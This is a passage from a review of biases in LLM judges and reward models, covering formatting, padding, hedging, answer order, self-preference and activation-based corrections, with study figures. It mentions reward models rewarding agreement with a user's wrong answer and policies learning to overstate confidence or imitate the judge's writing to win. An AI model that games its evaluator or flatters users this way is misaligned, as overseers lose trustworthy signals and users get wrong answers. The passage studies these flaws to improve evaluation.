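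Soumik recorded only verdicts, and the judges date from 2024 and 2025. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Soumik also tested a longer prompt, in both answer orders, that combined this reasoning with a scoring rubric. It raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude still favored markdown as strongly as it had at first, with a style bias of 0.73.

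Restyling both answers has much less effect, as expected when the cue gap is close to zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite both answers in each pair in a more formal and authoritative tone. Their seven judges gave the same verdict as before on 91% to 98% of pairs.

### Padding and filler

The main experiment on length in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* makes the wrong answer longer than the correct one. GPT-4o expanded correct answers from public question sets into explanations of three to five sentences, then wrote a counterpart to each with one planted error, such as an invented fact, a reversed inference or a missing condition. The 2,092 pairs cover medicine, law, math, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o then padded only the wrong answer to about twice its length, keeping the error. The judges had to pick one answer from each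 pair, with no ties allowed.

| Judge | Same verdict after padding | Right both times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 51.0% |

GPT-4o judged about nine pairs in ten correctly without padding, but only 62% correctly both with and without it. Padding must therefore have overturned correct verdicts on nearly 30% of all pairs, rather than just breaking ties.

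The table doesn't reliably rank the judges by how much they favor length, for two reasons. First, the judges that resisted padding were almost exactly the ones that were good at spotting invented facts (the rank correlation between the two abilities is 0.96 across the seven judges). A judge that clearly detects the error finds a large quality gap between the answers, which can outweigh the padding even if that judge favors length as much as the others do. Second, only wrong answers were made longer, so a judge that disfavored length would look perfectly robust.

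Some judges may dislike added length. Soumik also compared 50 answers, averaging 64 words, with versions averaging 178 words that added elaboration but no new facts. Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer version, while GPT-4o was neutral (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one (−0.12). In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those pairs by actual length.

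GPT-4o looks neutral in this test and badly biased in the other one. The prompt may explain part of the difference. When Soumik asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before its verdict, its score rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's rose from −0.12 to +0.06. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* also prompted judges to give a rationale before the verdict, and to look for the answer that was "more accurate, complete, and reliable". Asking for completeness could favor padding. The padded answers also differed in whether they contained an error, which extra text can hide.

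The judges' absolute scores also depend on the source of the wrong answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them for 200 of the questions, every judge did worse on every kind of error, by up to 40 points on invented facts, although GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as about equally subtle. The ranking of the judges mostly stayed the same.

### Length or information

An early attempt to separate a judge's taste for length from its response to content came from Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They proposed that the quality a judge perceives is the sum of two parts:

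perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and tone. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, estimated with conditional entropy, which roughly measures how much the answer contains that the question doesn't already determine.

In one study, GPT-4 judged its own ordinary answers against answers it had written under special instructions. Some instructions made the answers biased, illogical or toxic while keeping the entropy about the same, and these answers won far fewer than half of their comparisons. Other instructions asked for more or less detail, and GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones. The most telling test repeated the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, and GPT-4 preferred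 the single copy.

That result rules out a judge that simply counts words, but repetition is an obvious defect, so the result is weak evidence about how judges treat well-written filler. In the other tests, entropy rose with word count, so the effect of information is hard to separate from the effect of length. Those comparisons also aren't strictly controlled edits, because an instruction to be detailed changes what the answer contains. Hu and colleagues proposed comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which removes the length advantage without requiring an explanation of it.

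Later evidence supports part of their account. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, and all five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. So judges can detect when a longer answer contains more information. But three of the five also preferred longer answers that added no facts, which information mass can't explain.

### Reward models that penalize verbose answers

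The early reward models in the previous section strongly favored longer responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer ones still do. It covered five models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family (one of which led a major leaderboard at the time), a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model built on DeBERTa.

Llama-3.1-8B wrote 100 solutions to each grade-school math problem, from which one right and one wrong solution were sampled, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the right solution to be longer, averaging 477 words. The test is whether the right solution scores higher than the wrong one, and whether the result changes when the longer version replaces the original.

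| Reward model | Concise right answer beats wrong one | Verbose right answer beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect answers when their lengths were similar, and chose the correct one only when it was much longer. The four newer models did worse as the correct answer got longer, losing between 8 and 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the preference for length from the training data, which seem to have gone too far.

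Another possible explanation is that some of the verbose rewrites contain mistakes and deserve the penalty. Fein and colleagues verified the original solutions but report no such check on the rewrites, and an 8-billion-parameter model could easily introduce a mistake when expanding a solution to nearly three times its length.

Across the answers in RewardBench2, a general test set without controlled edits, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. This may be because longer answers there are better, or because prompts that call for long answers get higher scores. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlations were much weaker, between −0.06 and +0.13. So the same reward model's scores can appear to rise with length, fall with it or be unrelated to it, depending on which answers one compares.

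### Hedging in reward models

Fein and colleagues also compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." on four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. They argue that a reward model should rank the direct right answer first, then the hedged right answer, then the hedged wrong one, and the direct wrong one last. On this view, a reward model can favor directness in right answers, but it errs if it ranks a direct wrong answer above a hedged answer, whether the hedged answer is right or wrong.

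All five models were less accurate when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't. The average drop was 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9 for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. On math questions, the Skywork model based on Llama scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one in only 26.5% of cases, so hedging affected its preferences more than correctness did.

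They usually made the second error too, preferring the direct version of a wrong answer to the hedged one. The same Skywork model preferred the hedged version in at most 10% of cases on any of the four sets. The exception was the Allen Institute's model, which preferred it 63% of the time on one set of trivia-like questions. The preference for direct answers depended little on whether the model would otherwise have got the question right. On math, the Skywork model preferred the direct version of the right answer every time in both cases.

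A 22.6-point loss is stronger evidence than winning ties would be, because the hedge had to outweigh a difference in correctness. But these reward models get no reference answer, and on many of the questions they did not strongly favor either answer, so the hedge had only a small difference in score to overcome.

### Hedging in prompted judges

The best-known test of hedging with prompted judges is the EMBER benchmark, from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing to trivia and search questions, which people had already labelled for correctness. They chose expressions of certainty and uncertainty based on how often language models use them. GPT-4o then added one kind or the other to the answers, and people checked the results. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and one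 candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct.

| Judge | Accepts plain right answer | Accepts hedged right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

These results are for GPT-4's answers. On New Bing's answers, the drop for GPT-4o was smaller, from 88.9% to 82.3%. Hedges also made most judges more likely to reject wrong answers, so they seem to push verdicts toward "incorrect" whether or not the answer is right. People showed no such effect. Three annotators for each version judged 100 answers, and they were 87.3% accurate on the plain answers and 87.0% accurate on the hedged ones.

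EMBER also pairs right and wrong answers to the same instruction. Hedging only the right answer lowered the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% for GPT-4o and from 77.0% to 46.8% for Llama-3-8B. In a separate test judged by Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time, and adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut this to 22.8%.

One result in EMBER complicates the idea that judges reward confidence. Most judges also preferred plain wording to emphatically confident wording, though by less than they preferred it to hedged wording. Some of the added phrases are awkward, such as "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds" in an answer about 5 seconds, so the judges may partly have been reacting to clumsy writing.

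*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) shows how much the wording of the edits can matter. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge of short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In a pilot, it accepted 95% of correct answers when they were stated directly and 60% when they were hedged. But the pilot had only 20 correct answers of each kind, built from five questions, so the gap amounts to seven answers. The researchers read the errors and found unnatural or ambiguous phrasing, especially in the Hindi templates.

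They rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 320 questions and 5,120 answers. The pointwise penalty disappeared. The judge now accepted 99.84% of the direct right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones. The pairwise preference did not disappear:

| Pair | Direct answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right against direct wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

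### Why the penalty appears in one test and not in another

A single small penalty for hedging could produce all of Datta and Baitalik's results on right answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a match with the reference adds 6 to a judge's internal score, a hedge subtracts 0.5, and the judge accepts any answer that scores above zero. A direct right answer scores 6 and a hedged one 5.5, so the judge accepts both. When it compares the two side by side, it always picks the direct answer, which is ahead by half a point. Against a wrong answer that scores −6, the hedged right answer is ahead by 11.5, so the hedge doesn't change which one the judge picks.

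The answers in EMBER were probably much closer to the line between accepting and rejecting. They were real model outputs, which are longer and don't always match the reference neatly. One answer that the human labels count as correct dates the link between jelly beans and Easter to the early 20th century, while the reference gives the 1930s. A small edit is enough to change the verdict on an answer like that. EMBER also includes stronger hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which can sound like a refusal, while Datta and Baitalik used milder ones such as "I think" and "probably".

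It's also possible that the judges differ. EMBER didn't include GPT-4o-mini, the only judge Datta and Baitalik tested. In EMBER, GPT-4-turbo didn't consistently penalize hedging in pointwise scoring but did penalize it in pairwise comparisons, where its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3% when the right answer was hedged. Datta and Baitalik's final test showed the same pattern.

The simple model doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini called a tie on 89% of the pairs in which both answers were wrong. The quality gap is also zero for these pairs, so the direct answer should have won almost every time. Perhaps the judge treats all wrong answers as equally bad and compares wording only among answers that match the reference. The task may also have favored direct answers, because the judge had to pick the more correct answer and a direct one is closer in form to a short reference answer than one that begins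 with "I think". Datta and Baitalik describe the result as specific to this task, not as a general bias against hedging.

Judges accept caution when it is part of what makes an answer true. In a quarter of the pairs in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the planted error was an overclaim: GPT-4o had removed the qualifications from a correct statement and made it absolute. Each of the seven judges preferred the qualified version in 94% to 99% of cases. Judges were somewhat worse at noticing when a necessary condition was missing altogether. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate judge overall, did worst at this, with 86%.

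### How sure a judge is when it breaks a tie

A preference that wins 1,276 of 1,280 comparisons looks like a confident one, but it needn't be. Developers usually run judges at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model pick its likeliest output more often. For a choice between two verdicts, if the model gives one of them probability p, then at temperature T it picks that verdict with probability

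σ(logit(p) / T)

Soumik used a temperature of 0.1, at which a judge that gives the markdown version a probability of 62% picks it 99% of the time. At a temperature of zero, which Li, Liu and colleagues used where they could, a judge that gives it 51% picks it every time. A lopsided win rate on tied pairs therefore shows that the judge leans the same way on nearly every pair, but not how strongly. The relation between probability and win rate is less direct if the judge writes out its reasoning first.

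Two answers from the same policy are often about equally good, so a cue that only breaks ties can still decide many of the comparisons the policy learns from. Weighting those verdicts by the judge's confidence would weaken the cue's influence if that confidence is 62% and strengthen it if it is 99%. The studies of prompted judges in this section don't show which is the case, because they measured verdicts or win rates and didn't report the judge's confidence. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, cues mostly flipped uncertain verdicts, but those tests used models built to output probabilities.

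Flipped verdicts are more informative when one answer is right and the other is wrong. When padding made GPT-4o switch from the right answer to the wrong one, the padding affected the verdict more than GPT-4o's original preference for the right answer did. If the cue model is correct, padding should also have made GPT-4o less confident in the right verdicts that didn't flip, but these experiments can't test this because they didn't measure confidence.

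### Removing a cue from a reward model

Reward models make this easier, because their scores are a direct output. Fein and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the direction that represents a cue, removed it, and measured what happened to the scores. They took the activations h from the final layer at the last token, just before the model turns them into a score. To find the direction p for length, they averaged h over verbose right answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. They then replaced each h with

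h − α (p · h) p

where p · h measures how much of the cue the answer contains and α sets how much of it to remove. With α = 1, nothing along that direction remains. In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, w · h, so the procedure lowers the score by α (p · h)(w · p). In words, the correction is the amount of the cue in the answer times how much the model pays for it. If the model penalizes the cue, w · p is negative and the score of a verbose answer goes up.

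The method worked well for length. With a verbose right answer, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the Allen Institute's model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as its accuracy with concise answers, which suggests it had been using little besides length. These results don't settle whether the verbose rewrites contained errors, because the direction would pick up anything that tends to distinguish the rewrites from the originals, including errors.

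The average loss of 22.6 points for hedging almost disappeared. The remaining preference for directness also made more sense, because the models now mostly preferred direct wording on questions they got right and hedged wording on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed within a point of its original 70.1% after each of these corrections.

Fein and colleagues also report the average margin between preferred and rejected answers on RewardBench2, the only direct evidence on confidence from any of these experiments. Removing the hedging direction from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its average margin from 10.7 to 7.6, while its accuracy went from 85.4% to 86.0%. Another Skywork model's margin fell from 20.2 to 5.2, but the margin of the Allen Institute's model barely changed (2.8 before and 2.9 after). In the two models whose margins fell, a large part of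 the apparent confidence came from a direction that did not improve accuracy. However, removing any direction that the score depends on can shrink the margins, and if they all shrank by the same proportion, the ranking of verdicts by confidence would not change. Showing that hedging distorts confidence would require comparing margins on pairs that differ in hedging with margins on pairs that don't.

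A large bias on edited answers doesn't always affect which answers a reward model selects in practice. For each of 807 math problems, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 solutions and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Removing the length direction raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% but changed the newer models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The Allen Institute's model had lost 25 points on verbose answers, but here its accuracy only fell from 71.5% to 71.3%. Its scores had almost no correlation with length among answers to the same problem, probably because few of the samples were as wordy as the deliberate rewrites.

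The correction can also remove useful information. Another test used answers that ended with a label of low, medium or high confidence, and measured whether the reward model favored higher labels on questions it got right. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork model based on Llama. Reward models that favor high stated confidence regardless of correctness are a particular concern because policies can learn to overstate their confidence.

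The method worked less well on other biases. All five models were more accurate when the correct option was in certain positions in a list, and removing the position directions helped DeBERTa a lot but most of the others only a little. Agreement with the user was even harder to correct. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it on 24% to 63% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. After the correction, the Allen Institute's model agreed with wrong suggestions on math questions more often (89%, up from 76%). On questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it accepted the user's correct suggestion only 28% of the time, down from 96%.

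Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend slightly on which model's writing an answer resembles. They measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favored text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Because the answers were not edited, part of the correlation may reflect quality. No single direction captured this preference. A correction that works may still shift the problem to another cue. In one training experiment, a length penalty raised the policy's stated confidence.

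## Swap and authorship tests: answer order and likeness to the judge

Swapping the order of two answers can't change their quality, as rewriting them might, so if the verdict changes after a swap, the cause must be order or chance. Authorship is harder to test because nobody can change who wrote an answer without changing the answer. To test whether an AI judge favors its own writing, researchers therefore need an independent estimate of which answer should have won.

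### The swap test

In a swap test, a judge compares the same two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) ran this test on early judges and found that most favored the answer shown first. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger swap test in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*. Their 15 judges gave over 150,000 verdicts on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Each judge compared answers from many models with a fixed baseline answer.

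The study summarized the verdicts with three measures, including repetition stability and position consistency. Repetition stability is the share of repeats of an identical prompt that give the most common verdict. With the study's three repeats, a judge that flips a coin between two options scores 0.75 on average, so only scores well above that are evidence of stability. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. A judge that flips a coin scores 50% on average, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0%.

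Preference fairness measures which position the judge favors when its verdicts are inconsistent. The published formula weights and rescales two counts, but for pairs it reduces to the share of pairs on which the judge favors whichever answer comes second, minus the share on which it favors whichever comes first. A score of +1 means the judge always picks the second answer, and −1 means it always picks the first.

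| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 82% | +0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 82% | +0.01 | 76% | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.96 | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 62% | +0.23 | 84% | +0.03 |
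| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 57% | +0.18 | 23% | +0.75 |

Most of these judges almost always made the same choice when given the same prompt again, but changed their choice on a fifth or more of the pairs when the answers were swapped, so chance can't explain the changes. There is also no fixed preference to correct for, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored neither position on MT-Bench but clearly favored the second answer on DevBench. Answer length had little to do with the effect of order.

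Shi and colleagues found that order matters most when the answers are close in quality, as the cue model predicts. Their evidence is partly circular, though. They measured the quality gap by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, and they counted every inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. A judge that is consistent on only 60% of pairs therefore can't produce a win rate above 80% or below 20%, however unequal the answers are. Order effects were also more common on pairs where the 15 judges disagreed, which is better evidence for the prediction. Lukassen and colleagues' finding that cues mostly flip uncertain verdicts is consistent with this.

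### Whether the judges or the test pairs changed

Recent studies disagree on whether answer order still affects newer models. Soumik's 2026 study found negligible order effects in five judges, but *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a position bias of 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Soumik's five, and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, both above its 0.10 threshold for calling a judge biased. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answers in 1,120 pairs led to contradictory judgments in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for Llama-3-8B.

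Llama 3.3-70B offers a more direct comparison, because several studies used it. Soumik found almost no order effect, and Shi and colleagues found 80% and 89% consistency. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only pairs that two other models had scored as equally good. One answer in each pair was designated, and Llama 3.3-70B picked that answer in both orders 27% of the time. Since either answer could be the designated one, the model must have kept its choice after the swap on about twice as many pairs, or 54%. The prompts also differed, but the obvious explanation for much of the drop is that the answers were closer in quality.

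The judges seem to have improved as well. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistent on about 84% of these equal-quality pairs and LongCat-Flash-Chat on 87%, slightly more than the best judges in the older study on MT-Bench. But Llama-3.2-3B was consistent on only about 1%, so it chose almost entirely by position.

Measuring only a judge's average preference for one slot can also hide an order effect. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3-70B changed its choice on 20% of the pairs when the order changed, but its fairness score was close to zero because it favored the first slot about as often as the second.

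### Repeating the same question

A developer who can't get token probabilities might ask the judge several times and treat agreement as confidence. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how stable such verdicts are. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. The flip rate for a pair is the share of runs that did not give the most common verdict:

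flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict) / (number of runs)

The flip rate averaged 13.6% overall, but about half the questions averaged 3% and the rest 24%. One question reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also call a tie. When the judges scored each answer separately, the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points out of ten for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, smaller than the typical noise of 0.6 points in a single score. So the judges often picked a winner when their own scores hardly distinguished the answers.

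A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases. It took 3 votes to reach 90% agreement on average and 11 to reach 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority, which may be wrong. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests, an effect that repeating the original prompt would not reveal.

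These flip rates probably reflect both chance and answer order, because Yagubyan randomized the order between runs. A judge with no randomness that always picks the same slot on a given pair would flip about 50% of the time on that pair. At a temperature of zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, with one question still at 50%. The paper attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in how the service runs the model, but if the order still varied, flips caused by a slot preference would look the same.

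The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 72% of questions. That number is hard to interpret because the paper uses "Response A" to mean the answer shown first in one part and the answer written by GPT-4o-mini in another. In a randomized design, it can't be both. The 72% may reflect GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

Repeating a comparison in a fixed order, by contrast, can hide an order effect completely. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself more than any other judge, at 0.992, but was also among the most biased by position. A reader who treated that 0.992 as confidence would think the judge was nearly certain of verdicts that swapping the answers would often overturn.

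### What two orders reveal about confidence

A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped is a sign of low confidence. Comparing the two orders separates the judge's margin for answer A into m, its preference for the answer itself, and s, its bonus for the first slot. The margin is m + s when A comes first and m − s when A comes second, so the verdict changes only if s is larger than m in absolute value. A changed verdict therefore means that position affected the judge more than content did. The test is also informative when a judge's token probabilities are stuck near 0 or 1. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.999 in one order and 0.001 in the other, the average, 0.5, describes its preference between the answers much better than either probability does. Some judges, such as Qwen3.5 in Li and colleagues' tests, are usually very confident even when a swap changes their verdict.

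*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures the size of the difference between the two judgments, not just whether the verdict flips. Letting the judge reason in writing before deciding always increased the average squared difference, even where it reduced the average absolute difference. Squaring gives more weight to large differences, so reasoning produced more cases of extreme disagreement. This would make sense if written reasoning makes the final verdict more certain, whichever answer it favors.

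Averaging the margins from both orders gives exactly m, so the slot bonus cancels out. Averaging probabilities, which is more common, keeps the same winner but pulls the result toward 50%. With m = 0.5 and s = 1, the probabilities of A are 0.82 and 0.38, which average 0.60, while m alone would give 0.62. With s = 4, the average is 0.51. A strong slot preference therefore makes the averaged confidence too low, which is a fairly harmless error if judgments are weighted by confidence. These results hold only if the slot bonus is the same in both orders. If a judge favors the first slot only when it holds a long answer, part of the bonus remains in the average.

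Averaging does not remove the effect of cues in the answers themselves, because those cues move with the answer. The margin m includes the judge's response to length, formatting and hedging as well as to quality. If a padded wrong answer wins in both orders, the result counts as a firm verdict under the swap test. Cleaning training data by keeping only the pairs that survive a swap could even make such cues more prominent. Among pairs of equal quality, the survivors would mainly be those where some other difference, such as length, outweighed the effect of answer order.

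### Why favoring one's own answers proves little

If GPT-4 prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model, its answers may be better. The 2023 study of MT-Bench raised the possibility that judges favor their own answers, but could not establish this bias because it had too little data and the differences were small. Later studies compare the judge's choices with an estimate of what an unbiased judge would have chosen, so the bias they measure depends heavily on that estimate.

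Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, to produce what they call gold judgments. Their measure is

bias = how often the judge picks its own answer − how often the panel picks it

When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judged each other's answers to general instructions, Qwen picked its own 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The panel picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, more often than Qwen itself did, so Qwen's choices don't look like a bias toward its own answers. On 100 instructions, the panel's overall win rates were close to those of human annotators (66% and 63% for the stronger model), though the two agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs.

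By this measure, small models were very biased and large ones hardly at all. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. All these scores are based on which answer the judge chose. Chen and colleagues averaged the token probabilities over both orders, but only to decide which answer had won.

A bad judge can get a high score on this measure even if it has no preference for its own answers. Suppose a tiny model writes answers that should win 8% of the time, and it can't tell good answers from bad ones. If it guesses, it picks its own answers half the time, so its measured bias is 50 minus 8, or 42 points. A strong model that guessed would get a negative score, because its answers should win more than half the time.

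### Comparing the judge's own bad answers with other models' bad answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this by asking how the judge treats somebody else's failures. They take cases where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, according to an answer key or a panel of models, and record the probability the judge gives to its own answer. They then replace that answer with one by another model that also lost to the same reference, and record the probability again. The difference is the bias:

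bias = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

The probabilities come from the verdict tokens, averaged over both orders. The team reran earlier experiments this way, including those of Chen and colleagues with the original answers. The results for general instructions reverse the apparent effect of size:

| Judge | Probability given to its own losing answer | Bias after correction, in points |
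|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest models gave any losing answer a probability of about 50%, as they would if they were guessing. The largest model made far fewer mistakes, but it gave its own losing answers more than twice the probability it gave other models' losing answers (22.3% against 10.4%).

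Across 37,448 pairs, the correction removed 89.6% of the measured bias on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. That average includes many weak judges, so it doesn't mean the bias is trivial everywhere. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the figure fell from 65.4% to a bias of 23.3 points for Llama 3.3-70B, and from 62.0% to 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4 showed the opposite bias on news summaries. On one dataset, it gave its own losing summaries a probability of 49.2%, which was 17.8 points less than it gave losing summaries by other models.

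Two answers that both lose to the same reference can still differ in quality. This could explain a result like GPT-4's if the other models' summaries were only slightly worse than the reference. Where there was an answer key, the team also tried using only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's own, and the overall findings held.

This design comes close to testing whether a cue moves confidence when correctness is fixed, since every answer it scores is a losing one. But an average probability can rise because the judge makes more wrong choices or because it is surer of the wrong choices it makes. The paper therefore also calculates the entropy of each vote, a measure of uncertainty:

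H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a judge's verdict is 1 bit when the judge considers both outcomes equally likely and zero when it is certain. The entropy when a judge assessed its own losing answers correlated at 0.85 with the entropy when it assessed other models' losing answers. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as sure of its verdict in both cases, so its uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the question rather than from who wrote the answer.

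The correlation shows only that judges tend to be unsure about the same kinds of cases whoever wrote the answer. It leaves open whether they are surer of errors in their own favor, because entropy doesn't show which answer a judge prefers. A judge that gives a wrong answer 70% when it wrote the answer and 30% when another model did has an entropy of 0.88 bits in both cases, although it prefers the wrong answer only in the first. Two series can also correlate strongly even if one is always higher than the other.

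### Pairs of equal quality

Yang and colleagues compare only answers rated equal in quality, so they don't have to decide which one deserved to win. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models to 100 instructions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of ten. On difficult cases near that threshold, human experts agreed with the classification 79.8% of the time. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally rated ones in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. The method takes the rate at which a judge picks its own answer and subtracts the rate at which it picks a designated answer when other models wrote both.

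| Judge | Picks its own answer | Picks a designated answer by another model | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Grok-3-Mini is biased after correcting for the pairs on which it had no firm choice, although its uncorrected score of 49.9% looks neutral. Of the 20 models, 8 significantly favored their own answers and 9 significantly favored those of others. LongCat-Flash-Chat was biased even though it was the best of the 20 at telling clearly better answers from worse ones.

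The baseline can't remove general tastes in style and length, although the paper argues that it does. Either of the other models' answers can be the designated one, so a taste for long answers helps the designated answer as often as it hurts it. The baseline is therefore about half the judge's position consistency, whatever the judge's tastes are. If a judge likes long answers and also writes them, the whole effect of that taste shows up as a preference for itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent modesty might likewise be a taste for some feature that its own answers have less of. The verdicts were also given at a temperature of zero, so they don't show how strong the preferences are.

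One remedy had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and take the majority. This reduced the bias of four strongly self-favoring models by 31.5% on average. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly, and Roytburg and colleagues also found mixed effects from reasoning.

### Whether judges favor text they find probable

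A judge can favor its own writing without recognizing it. It might prefer any text it finds predictable, and its own text is usually the most predictable. When a judge compares several answers by the same policy during training, a preference for an author can't affect which one wins, because they all have the same author. But some answers will be more predictable than others, so a preference for predictable text can affect the result, and the policy could learn to write more like the judge.

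The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to each successive token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token) )

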